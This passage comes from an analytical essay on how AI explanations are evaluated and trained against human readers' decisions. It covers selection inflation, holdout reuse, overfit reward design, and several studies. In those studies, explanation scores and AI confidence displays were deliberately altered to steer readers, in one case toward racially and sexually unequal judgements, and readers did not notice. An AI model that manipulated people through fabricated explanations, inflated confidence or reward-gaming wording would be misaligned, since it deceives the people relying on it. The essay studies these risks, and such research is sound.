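where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and *d* is 1 if the person later answers a question on the same topic correctly without help. One policy (a rule for choosing help) used λ = 0, so only immediate accuracy counted. Another used λ = 1, so only later unaided answers counted.

In the first experiment, 316 people answered 21 questions with help and then six without. The policy for immediate accuracy beat the usual design, which always shows a recommendation and a reason, for people both high and low in need for cognition. With that policy, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. On the unaided questions, people low in need for cognition did better after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy, but those high in it did equally well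 after both. Neither group learned more from the learning policy than from the usual design.

The second experiment, with 964 people and more unaided questions, confirmed only the gain in immediate accuracy. The accuracy policy beat the usual design, and it also beat a policy that always showed the reason alone and a policy that chose help at random. Unaided scores did not differ significantly across the six conditions for either group, so the learning policy's one advantage did not appear again. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had too little to learn from, because only 15 questions came with help this time. Or the first result may have been luck, since it appeared in only one of the two groups.

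The accuracy policy succeeded mostly because it usually showed nothing when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, it showed the recommendation or the reason. For people low in need for cognition, it sometimes offered the button when the AI was wrong, which had much the same effect as showing nothing because they had clicked it only 21% of the time in the first study. This policy prevents mistakes on the current question but gives people nothing to use on the next one.

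It also required knowing when the AI was wrong. The researchers supplied this from the answer key, and they say a real system would have only an uncertain estimate. With two options, though, knowing that the recommendation is wrong means knowing the answer. A program with the same information could have answered every question correctly, so beating the AI's 71% is less of an achievement than it sounds. The comparison with the usual design is better evidence for the general point that rewarding better decisions raised accuracy with help but did not visibly improve skill without it.

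In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more when they always saw the reason alone than when they always saw the recommendation with it, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. Both differences were only just statistically significant and need replicating, but they are easy to explain, because each bad recommendation came with a true fact about exercise that a person could learn while getting the question wrong. On those questions, a reward for immediate decisions would have given a lower score to the help that taught more. People were also poor judges of what they had learned. Participants high in need for cognition thought they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, but their unaided scores showed no such difference.

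The unaided questions had the same format and topics as the earlier ones and came within minutes of them, in a session of about a quarter of an hour. They correspond to the third column of figures in the table above, where a cue rule works as well as before. The experiments therefore distinguish help from skill, but they don't show whether the skill was sound or whether any of it lasted until the next day.

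### Score inflation in schools

Schools provide much more evidence about what lasts, over a far longer period. In 1951, about 25 years before Goodhart's remark, the test designer E. F. Lindquist warned that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching. Researchers check whether this has happened by comparing results on a test that carries rewards and penalties with results on one that does not. In the United States the second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that tests a sample of pupils.

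Kentucky began to reward and sanction schools based on a new state test in the early 1990s. Two years later, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. By comparison, the gap in third-grade reading between small and large classes in a well-known Tennessee experiment was about a quarter of a standard deviation. State law required the Kentucky test to reflect NAEP's content outline, so it is hard to argue that the two tests measured different subjects. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that "the gains in the state test were bogus". Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than improved knowledge.

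An older study shows why new questions alone may not reveal the problem. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another after 1986. Maths scores fell when the new test arrived and then recovered. By 1990 the median school scored 4.3, the typical performance of a pupil three months into fourth grade. The researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. On comparable norms the median school scored 3.7, about six months of schooling lower. Other pupils took a parallel form of the current test, with fresh questions in the same style, and scored within a month of their official result. This close match also makes it unlikely that pupils did badly on the old test because they had no reason to try.

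In the terms used for explanations, the parallel form estimated *S_pool*, which agreed with *S_train*. The inflation was the gap between *S_pool* and *J*, which only a differently built test could reveal. The reading results were less clear, since the median school did about as well on the old test as on the new one. Texas wrote new questions every year but kept their format and content very similar. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group, while NAEP scores in the state rose by 0.13 to 0.15.

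Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, a reply to the Texas findings, disputes that such gaps show inflation, because scores should rise faster on a test that follows a state's curriculum than on a generic one. Teachers who move lessons towards the tested material may be doing what the state wants. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that state scores across the country rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years from 2009 to 2024, which it says could reflect either inflation or teaching closer to the curriculum. The objection has less force for Kentucky, where the gap was fifteen times as large.

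Schools and explanation models are both under strong pressure to raise a score that comes from predictable test items. They are most alike when they teach cue rules. A trick for scientific notation and a rule about vague wording both work as long as the question writers keep their habits.

The likeness is weaker for hints. A teacher prepares pupils without seeing the exam paper, whereas an explanation model reads each test item, and the reader sees its words while deciding. This is closer to a teacher pointing to the right answer during the exam. Koretz leaves cheating out of his analysis, so the school figures are little help in estimating how far hints could inflate a score. Kentucky's teachers could also tell coaching from teaching, and said so when asked, but a training run receives only the score, which doesn't separate the two.

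### When a hint is enough

The purposes also differ, because schools teach children to read unaided, while some people who use explanations will always have them available. A driver with a reliable navigation system loses little by not learning the route. In the worked example, the hint gives 80% with the explanation and 50% without it, and the method gives 70% either way. The hint therefore leads to more correct decisions overall if people have the explanation for more than two-thirds of them. The second exercise experiment gives this view some support, because the accuracy policy improved decisions and the researchers detected no loss of unaided skill. A loss that builds up over months would not have shown in so short a session.

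The answer depends on what the reader is there for. In the example, the model knows the answer 90% of the time and readers of its hint are right 80% of the time, so if only accuracy matters, the system should show its answer or decide by itself. But a person usually stays in the loop to catch the AI's mistakes, and a hint is least useful for that. On the one item in ten where the model is wrong, three-quarters of the readers follow the hint to the wrong answer and half of the rest guess wrong, which leaves 12.5% correct. Readers with the careful method would still be right about 70% of the time on these items, provided they find them no harder than the others. The hint is still ten points ahead over all items, so the choice depends on how much worse it is to miss one of the AI's errors than to make an ordinary mistake.

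## How much does reusing the same test inflate the score, and does rotating the items fix it?

The third-graders in Koretz and colleagues' study did about as well on new questions in the style of their official test as on the test itself, so hardly any of the inflation came from the particular questions. Reusing the same items is a bigger risk when training explanations, because training tries thousands of explanations on those items and keeps whichever score best.

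### Choosing the best candidate also chooses its luck

Suppose a developer has *K* candidates, which could be separate explanation models or saved versions of one model. Every candidate writes explanations for the same *m* items, and the same *n* people decide on every item with every candidate's explanation. Nobody would sit through that many decisions, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The measured accuracy of candidate *k* is

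$$S_k = A_k + P_k + I_k + R_k$$

Here *A* is the candidate's true accuracy, averaged over all the people and items that could have come from the same sources. *P* is the error from the people sampled, which is positive if this candidate's style happens to suit them better than people in general. *I* is the same kind of error for the items. *R* is the remaining error, such as one person's slip on one item. An item that is easy with every candidate's explanation adds nothing to these errors, because it doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

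The developer picks the candidate with the highest *S*, which favours high *A* but also high *P*, *I* and *R*. If all the candidates are equally good and the errors are roughly normal (bell-shaped), the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy on average by

$$c_K\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_I^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}}$$

The three σ's are the standard deviations of the errors for a single item, a single person and a single decision. The factor *c_K* is the average value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for 20 candidates.

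In an invented case, 20 equally good candidates are each tested with 100 people on 40 items. The candidate-by-item spread is 15 points, meaning that a candidate's explanations typically do 15 points better or worse on an item than the candidate's average and the item's difficulty would predict. The candidate-by-person spread is 10 points, and a single right-or-wrong decision has a spread of about 50. The items then contribute an error of 15/√40, or 2.4 points, the people 10/√100, or 1.0, and the remaining noise 50/√4000, or 0.8. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a total error of 2.7 points. The best of 20 equally good candidates is expected to score 1.87 times that, or 5.0 points, above its true level. If every candidate really leads 60% of people to the right answer, the winner will appear to lead 65%.

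| Invented case | Average inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 100 people, 40 items | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 people, 40 items | 4.5 points |
| 100 people, 400 items | 2.4 points |
| Winner of the 100-person, 40-item test, retested on new people with the old items | 3.9 points |
| Same winner, retested on new items with the old people | 0.7 points |
| Same winner, retested on new people and new items | 0 |

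Recruiting ten times as many people removes only half a point of the inflation, because the item error doesn't change. Retesting on new people is more misleading. The score falls by about one point, which most developers would take as a successful replication, but nearly four points of it are still luck. These figures depend on the spreads I invented. If the candidate-by-person spread were about 24 points instead of 10, people would contribute as much error as items.

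Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. On the original test, it would be about 8.7 points with 1,000 equally good candidates and 13 with a million. Selection is still worth doing when candidates differ. If their true accuracies had a spread of 3 points, the winner of 20 would on average be 4.2 points better than a typical candidate but would score 7.5 points higher on the test.

### Items are a sample too

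Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because their participants respond to words, faces or stories that someone chose from many possible ones. Herbert Clark raised it for language experiments in a classic 1973 paper. As Chang and Lane (2016) report his point in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, when the number of participants grows, an analysis that ignores differences between stimuli becomes almost certain to find an effect that does not exist. The reason is the same as in the table. A candidate's luck with 40 particular items is a real difference on those items, and each extra participant makes the estimate of it more precise, so a significance test will eventually detect it.

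Chang and Lane illustrate this with made-up ratings of ice cream and cake. Three people rate three flavours of ice cream, and three others rate cakes in the same flavours. Ice cream averages 6.7 and cake 4. The usual analysis, which averages over flavours, finds a preference for ice cream (*p* = 0.001). In one version of the data, ice cream scores higher in every flavour. In the other, it scores six points higher in one flavour and one point lower in another. Each person's average is the same in both versions, so the usual result is too. An analysis that treats both the people and the flavours as random samples gives *p* = 0.019 for the consistent version and 0.18 for the other. Three flavours are too few to tell whether the next one would favour cake.

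Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that the usual analysis can produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. The practice has persisted. In two 2015 issues of a leading journal on memory and learning, Chang and Lane found 34 articles whose conclusions were meant to hold for other people and other stimuli, but only 12 used an analysis that supports such a claim.

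*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much the effect varies across people and items and widens its margin of error accordingly. For explanations, this fairly tests whether one candidate beats another. It does not reduce the error that comes from the particular items used or, by itself, correct for picking the best of twenty candidates.

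Shrinking the error takes more items but not necessarily more decisions, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. If 30 people each make decisions about the same 15 items, the study collects 450 decisions but samples only 15 items. If each person gets a separate set of 15, the same 450 decisions cover 450 items, and the study is always better at detecting a real difference. Where 450 items are too many to make, they suggest splitting people into groups, for example three groups of ten, each with its own 15 items. They cite a meta-analysis in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items, and they show that with so few items the chance of detecting a real effect can stay well below 100% however many people take part.

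By this standard, Shu and colleagues collected their data sensibly, because they spread the first round of decisions thinly over thousands of texts instead of having hundreds of people judge a few dozen. Judd and colleagues also warn against the easy way to reduce item error, which is to make the items more alike. For example, researchers who study faces often edit out beards and other oddities, which makes the results more precise but limits them to faces without those features.

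### When more selection makes things worse

In the cases so far, more selection has inflated the winner's score, but the winner has been no worse than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out when more selection makes the goal itself worse. In their model the measure is the goal plus an error, *M* = *G* + ξ, and someone selects an ever smaller top fraction by *M*. If the error is normally distributed, selecting harder keeps improving the goal, although the link between measure and goal among the top candidates slowly fades. If the error follows a power law, in which enormous values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, the goal first improves and then falls back to what picking at random would have given.

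Even a good candidate needs a fairly large error to pass a high threshold, and a bad candidate needs a larger one. If errors follow a power law, the average error above a level *x* exceeds *x* by an amount proportional to *x*, so a candidate that needs a larger error also tends to overshoot the threshold by more. Among the candidates that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worst ones.

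El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for this case is that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal is safe for picking the top 14% of candidates, but not a smaller share. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also prove that the result can be arbitrarily bad when the error's tail is heaviest for the worst candidates.

Decision accuracy can't exceed 100%, so neither the score nor its error can have a true power-law tail, but rare, large errors are still a problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a recipient simulator scores almost all hints exactly, and that their true accuracies average 60% with a spread of 3 points. One hint in a thousand contains odd phrasing for which the simulator predicts 95%, although real readers would be right only 45% of the time.

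| Hints the winner is chosen from | Accuracy the simulator predicts for the winner | Accuracy real readers reach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| 100 | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 85.7% | 54.1% |

A developer who tested the simulator's top pick from eight hints on real readers would find the simulator nearly perfect. When it picks from a hundred hints, readers still do better than before. When it picks from a thousand, the odd phrasing usually scores highest, and readers do worse than they would with a random hint.

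A simulator also makes errors that averaging over more simulated readers can't remove. Averaging the five networks in Shu and colleagues' simulator cancels mistakes that the networks make independently. But all five learned from the same decisions and use the same internal representation of the text, so they will share some mistakes, and these recur every time a similar hint is scored in training.

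El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a toy example in which a program recommends content to a person whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the test underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. They don't treat this as evidence about real systems. But explanations do change their readers, who may trust them more or check them less after a month, and a ten-minute test would miss that.

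### Ways to protect a test, and what they cost

The oldest protection is for the developer to set aside some items and people before training, make every choice without them, and then test the chosen candidate on them once. Because the candidate wasn't chosen for its score on this test, the score is as likely to be too low as too high. Shu and colleagues' final experiment was a test of this kind, so selection did not inflate its accuracy figures.

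A one-time test still has ordinary noise. The hypothetical test with 100 people and 40 items would measure a candidate's accuracy to within 5 points either way at best. A one-time test also can't guide training, because a developer who changes the model after a disappointing result and tests again is reusing the test. Developers are most tempted to do this when the items were expensive.

To spread the use over more items, the developer can build a bank, draw a new set for each round of training and retire the old ones. In the invented case, if ten rounds use 40 new items each and the developer picks the candidate with the best average, the inflation falls from 5.0 to 2.4 points, the same as if all 400 items were used at once. If each round also brings new people, it falls to about 1.6. Repeatedly drawing 40 items at random from a fixed bank of 400 does no better than using all 400 at once,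 because the run eventually uses them all. Once the bank is used up, the developer can avoid reuse only by writing new items.

Rotating the items also makes rounds hard to compare. If accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, the explanations may have improved or the new items may be easier. The developer can carry a few items over between rounds, which means reusing them, or run an unchanged reference model in every round, which requires extra decisions. I think the second option is better because it keeps all the items new. The test makers Koretz describes faced the same choice and kept the questions similar instead.

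A computerised adaptive exam chooses each question based on the examinee's earlier answers. Without a limit, it would show the most informative questions to nearly everyone, and examinees could then pass them on. Testing programmes therefore cap the share of examinees who see any one question, for instance by randomly skipping some questions that the exam picks too often. This makes the exam slightly less precise, because it has to use less informative questions.

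For explanations, the cap would apply to how often an item contributes to a reward, since information leaks into the model through the reward. Each person should also see an item only once, or they may remember the answer. A run of 1,000 updates with 40 items each would need 4,000 items if each could count at most ten times, whereas Shu and colleagues had 1,130 texts for training their explanation model. The cap also discards good items along with overused ones, and nothing in the exam literature establishes the right cap for a language model, which might pick up a regularity from far fewer than ten exposures.

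### A holdout that can be reused

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, instead limit how much anyone learns from the test. Their method, Thresholdout, needs a working set, which the developer can use freely, and a holdout set, which only a program can access. Applied to explanations, it would work as follows.

1. The developer submits a candidate, and the program computes its accuracy on both sets.
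2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points plus a little random noise, the program reports the working-set figure. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the program reports the holdout figure with noise added and takes one off a budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. Here the noise limits how much any one test item can influence an answer, so a developer can't use the answers to fit the items. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

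They also simulated what happens without Thresholdout. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could really beat 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data. When the analyst used the holdout through Thresholdout instead, the accuracy estimate was valid.

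This inflates the score in a different way from picking the best of 20 candidates. Each attribute had a tiny advantage by chance, and the analyst gained 13 points by combining hundreds of them. An explanation model could do the same with wording. An adjective that happens to help on these items, or a sentence order that happens to help these readers, would add almost nothing by itself, but a training run can accumulate a great many such choices.

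By my calculation, the theorem requires about 7 million holdout items to answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence, even with an overfitting budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend anyone to use the theorem's constants directly, and their simulation worked with 10,000 cases and much looser settings. But the theorem also assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand decisions by the same ten readers are not independent, so a test of explanations would need new people as well as new items.

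A reusable holdout also could not supply the reward, because reinforcement learning needs a graded score for every explanation. Most of the time, Thresholdout's output shows only that it has detected no overfitting, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a later method that returns only yes or no. Researchers could still use a reusable holdout to check saved versions of the model periodically and stop a run that has started to overfit.

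### Test sets that survived years of reuse

For about a decade, machine learning researchers tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested old and new classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model scored 83% on the original test set and 72% on the new one.

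Recht and colleagues argue that overfitting from reuse didn't cause this drop. If it had, later models should have lost the most, because they had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old images, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, an early method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best recent model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 points on the new one. Chance can't explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover nearly the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

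Their study can't fully separate the effect of reusing the test from the effect of changing the images. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoid this problem by analyzing 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions for a common set of cases. Kaggle usually splits the cases at random, shows contestants a leaderboard based on one part, and ranks them at the end on the other part. So any systematic gap between the two scores should come from fitting the leaderboard. In the competitions scored on accuracy, the gap was mostly tiny, and even among the top tenth of submissions it was usually under one point. Roelofs and colleagues doubt whether common rules against reusing test sets make results more reliable.

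I think the evidence is sound, and it gives good reason to doubt that a test becomes worthless after a few hundred uses. But it transfers poorly to explanations, mainly because the tests used for them are much smaller. The most popular of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 leaderboard cases. At that size, the formula for the best of *K* candidates predicts inflation of only about 0.4 points, even if every submission were equally good and their errors unrelated. For 1,000 submissions on 90 cases, it predicts 17 points.

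One of the exceptions, a competition with large gaps, had a leaderboard of 90 cases. Another had about 4,000 cases, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum. Tests of explanations need real people to decide each case, and a test with a few hundred items and a few dozen readers is much closer in size to these exceptions than to the popular competitions.

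Neither study looked for the kind of failure that Schuff and colleagues found on HotpotQA, where scores no longer tracked human ratings. Scoring new questions with the same formula would not have revealed that failure.

### Why training presses harder than researchers do

A Kaggle contestant trains a model on separate data with known answers and uses the leaderboard, which returns one number per submission, to choose between versions. In reinforcement learning, the reward items are the training data, and each explanation gets its own score. Shu and colleagues' model wrote eight hints for each of 1,130 training texts, so a single pass produced more than 9,000 scored hints, and each score changed the model slightly. This process is much closer to the analyst's combining of 500 lucky attributes than to choosing among 20 finished candidates.

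The explanation model can also tailor its wording to each item, and it has billions of parameters to store what worked. None of this proves that it will overfit. Each update has a small effect, the penalty for drifting from the original model limits the total change, and a pattern that helps on a thousand posts often helps on the next thousand. HD-RL's readers did better on unseen posts than the readers of any baseline. The 2019 experiments on reused test sets measured how much people adapt to a test, which gives little idea of how much a training run does.

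The developer also adds pressure to fit the test, by adjusting the reward until training works. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid world where an agent must eat as often as it can but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Designers usually give partial rewards as well, for example for drinking, to speed up learning. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the true score that agents reached. When they changed the learning algorithm or a setting such as the learning rate, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one, so a reward that looked excellent often worked that well only in the original setup.

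They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings for the same task. Of these experts, 68% ended up with a reward that was overfit to their other choices, and 53% wrote a reward for which the best strategy was something other than doing the task. For example, an agent rewarded too much for quenching its thirst does best by staying near the water and drinking. This was a toy problem with four numbers to set, and the experts could watch the agent.

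An outcome-grounded reward has a clearer target, because a decision is right or wrong. But someone still had to choose the sizes of the penalties and the floor in HD-RL's reward. If a developer tunes such numbers until readers do well on the validation items, the numbers will fit those items and may also fit Qwen 3.6. Rotating the items protects only against the first problem. To discover the second, a developer would have to train a different model with the same reward.

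### What new items can't fix

Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into a part due to reuse, a part due to differences between the old and new images, and chance. The first part corresponds to the overfitting term *S_train* − *S_pool* from earlier, and new items of any kind reveal it. The second is harder to remove. Two teams followed the same written procedure, took images from the same website and hired the same kind of workers to check them, yet accuracy on their tests differed by 11 points or more because of small choices about which images to keep. Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar view from the competitions, where some of the largest gaps came from splits that were not truly random.

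A developer who rotates items should therefore ask where the new ones come from. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new but comparable stimuli, which is a good way to test whether a result depended on particular items. But if the new items are made the same way as the old ones, they can't show whether the result depends on how the researchers make items. The cue rule worked because the team's wrong solutions were vague, and it will still work if the same team writes a thousand more vague ones.

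The Reddit study has the same limit. A hint about missing detail would probably keep working no matter how many new posts GPT-5.4 wrote from short summaries.

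## Do explanations learn to exploit the habits of the people who test them?

Training can fit explanations to the habits of readers as well as those of the people who make the items. Li and Yin (2024) deliberately fitted explanations to readers' habits in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their explanations scored each feature of a case by how strongly it pushed the AI towards or away from a recommendation, as the common methods LIME and SHAP do. For a census profile, the scores might show that a university degree pushed the AI towards "earns more than $50,000" and that short working hours pushed it the other way.

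Li and Yin recruited workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave each worker 15 decisions on one of four tasks. Every decision came with the AI's recommendation and a set of scores. Some workers saw LIME or SHAP scores, while others saw scores that had been blanked out or exaggerated at random, to learn how people react to unusual explanations. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network, the behaviour model, to predict a worker's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. This model is a kind of recipient simulator, but it was fitted to between 600 and 1,200 decisions per task, compared with 21,000 for HD-RL's simulator.

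| Task | AI's accuracy | Workers behind the behaviour model | Decisions it predicted correctly | People's accuracy with altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 78 | 74% | Higher |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 80 | 79% | Higher |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 72 | 65% | Higher |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 42 | 76% | No clear change |

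To alter an explanation, Li and Yin chose a target answer and searched for scores that made the behaviour model predict it. The search started from random numbers and adjusted them in up to 100 small steps, each in the direction that raised the predicted chance of the target answer. The total of the scores also had to support the AI's recommendation. This rule allows a wide range of scores. For example, +0.9 for age, −0.4 for education and −0.4 for working hours add up to a positive total, so they count as support for "more than $50,000", but a reader who cares about education and hours would probably reject the recommendation. The rule also may not have constrained the search much, because the penalty for breaking it in the paper's formula is either 0 or 1, which gives this kind of search no slope to follow.

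The search did not use the AI model, so the altered scores contain no information about why the AI made its recommendation. They are numbers that tend to occur with the target answer in the decisions of a few dozen workers.

In the test meant to improve decisions, Li and Yin set the target by combining a person's unaided answer with the AI's recommendation, rather than using the answer key. The statistical method they used to combine them was generally more accurate than either alone. They altered the explanation scores to steer readers towards the combined answer, and new Prolific workers made decisions with either the altered scores or the ordinary LIME or SHAP scores. Accuracy rose with the altered scores in three of the four tasks. On the toxicity task, people already got more than 80% right with the ordinary scores, which left little room for improvement.

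In an earlier test, Li and Yin had used the same search with unfair targets. In the income task the target was "more than $50,000" for every man and "less" for every woman, and in the reoffending task it was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not" for every white one. All participants saw the same AI recommendations. In both tasks, participants who saw altered scores treated the two groups more unequally, with a wider gap between the groups' false-positive rates (how often people wrongly answered "more than $50,000" or "will reoffend"). In the text-bias task the gap in missed cases widened, and in the toxicity task the evidence of an effect was weak.

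Participants rated the altered scores no differently from the ordinary ones on transparency, usefulness, satisfaction or trust, whether the altered scores improved their decisions or made them less fair. A developer who relied on such ratings would have missed both effects.

Shu and colleagues criticise this work for steering people to a chosen response without improving their understanding of the task. The criticism is fair, but their own reward also depends only on which answer a reader is predicted to click. However, an HD-RL hint quotes a phrase that the reader can look up in the post, whereas nobody can check a score of −0.4 for education.

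Li and Yin recruited US workers on Prolific for both stages of their study, with the same procedure and pay. The second group was made up of new people, so the gains weren't a fluke of the first few dozen participants. But the experiment can't show whether the altered scores work on people in general or only on people who do studies on Prolific.

### Confidence tuned to one group of readers

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) altered only the confidence that an AI displays with its advice. Participants answered questions, such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic, by placing a pointer on a scale between two answers. They then saw the AI's position on the same scale and could move their own. The AI's advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people, and it was usually more accurate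 than the participants. On the art task, which asked for the period of a painting, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice 90%, but participants changed their answer only about half the time.

The researchers fitted one small network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much. Using both, they searched for the best way to distort the displayed confidence. If *A* is the log-odds of the honest confidence (0 for 50%, 1.1 for 75%), the AI displays

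$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's actual confidence. The search settled on a large β, so the AI never appeared unsure.

In a randomised test with new US workers from Prolific, the exaggerated display improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. It also raised UK participants' accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities, with 50 people per task. With both countries combined, the gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009). The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate, so exaggeration probably worked by making people defer more to an adviser that was usually better than they were. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the display can mislead and do not recommend it for practical use.

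Their method also assumes that the next group will use advice as the last one did. Suppose that people alone are right 65% of the time, and that the AI's honest confidence is 55% on a third of the questions, 75% on another third and 95% on the rest. Sceptical readers adopt the AI's answer only when the displayed confidence is at least 85%, while trusting readers adopt it at 70% or more. With α = 1 and β = 0.8, the AI displays 73%, 87% and 98% instead of 55%, 75% and 95%.

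| Readers | Accuracy with the honest display | Accuracy with the exaggerated display |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (follow the AI at 85% or more) | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| Trusting (follow the AI at 70% or more) | 78.3% | 75.0% |

With the exaggerated display, sceptical readers accept advice they would otherwise ignore, and that advice is better than their own judgement. Trusting readers accept even the advice that is right only 55% of the time. A developer who tested the display on sceptics would see a gain of 3.3 points, but trusting readers who then used it would lose 3.3 points.

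Sceptics may also stop following the AI if they notice that it is right only 75% of the time when it displays 87% confidence. If they ignored it completely, their accuracy would fall back to 65%. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test for this, because their model assumes that each person's behaviour is fixed.

Miscalibration had the opposite effect in an experiment that did not tune it to the participants. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) assigned 126 people to an AI that displayed accurate, exaggerated or understated confidence while they identified cities from photographs. The distorted displays led to poor joint decisions, and people generally did not notice the distortion. The two studies are compatible, since a distortion can help when it offsets a known bias and harm when it does not. The benefit therefore depends on knowing how the particular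 readers use advice.

### People who take studies for a living

Paid online participants are unusual readers. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected the Prolific records of 408 workers from December 2022 to February 2026, covering 712,930 study sessions, or more than 1,700 per person on average. The researchers had selected experienced workers, and a few very active ones raise the average, so a typical Prolific participant has probably done far fewer. Still, someone who has done hundreds of studies has probably met many simulated AIs that make planned mistakes. *Testing the testing effect on prolific* lists reduced naivety from repeated exposure to studies among the known problems of online samples, along with multitasking and people misrepresenting themselves to qualify for a study.

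Experienced participants may be more suspicious of the AI than customers or colleagues would be, though none of these studies measured this. If they are, an explanation display tuned on Prolific participants would exaggerate to overcome their suspicion, and ordinary users would be like the trusting readers in the example above.

Who takes part can depend on the time of day. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada without setting quotas. About 71% of the respondents were British, although Prolific has nearly twice as many active workers in the United States as in the United Kingdom. This was partly because the survey went live during the British morning. A developer who collects rewards in daily batches could therefore be training on a different population each day.

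Payment affects effort as well. Li and Yin paid workers $1.20, plus a $1 bonus for getting more than 85% of the decisions right, or at least 13 of 15. Going by the AI's accuracy on each task, a worker who always followed it would earn the bonus about 65% of the time on the toxicity task but only about 4% of the time on the reoffending task. Once the bonus is out of reach, a worker's best way to earn more is to finish quickly and start another study.

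The programming evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had a different incentive. They earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full certainty and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence they earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program works would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. The researchers designed the payments to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. A recipient simulator fitted to such ratings would learn to predict confidence that is partly an effect of the pay.

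Time limits matter too. Wen and colleagues' reading evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words. Reading it all would have taken around 1,250 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument and quotations. An explanation that works on such readers may do little for someone with an hour to read the source.

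### When a chatbot makes the decision

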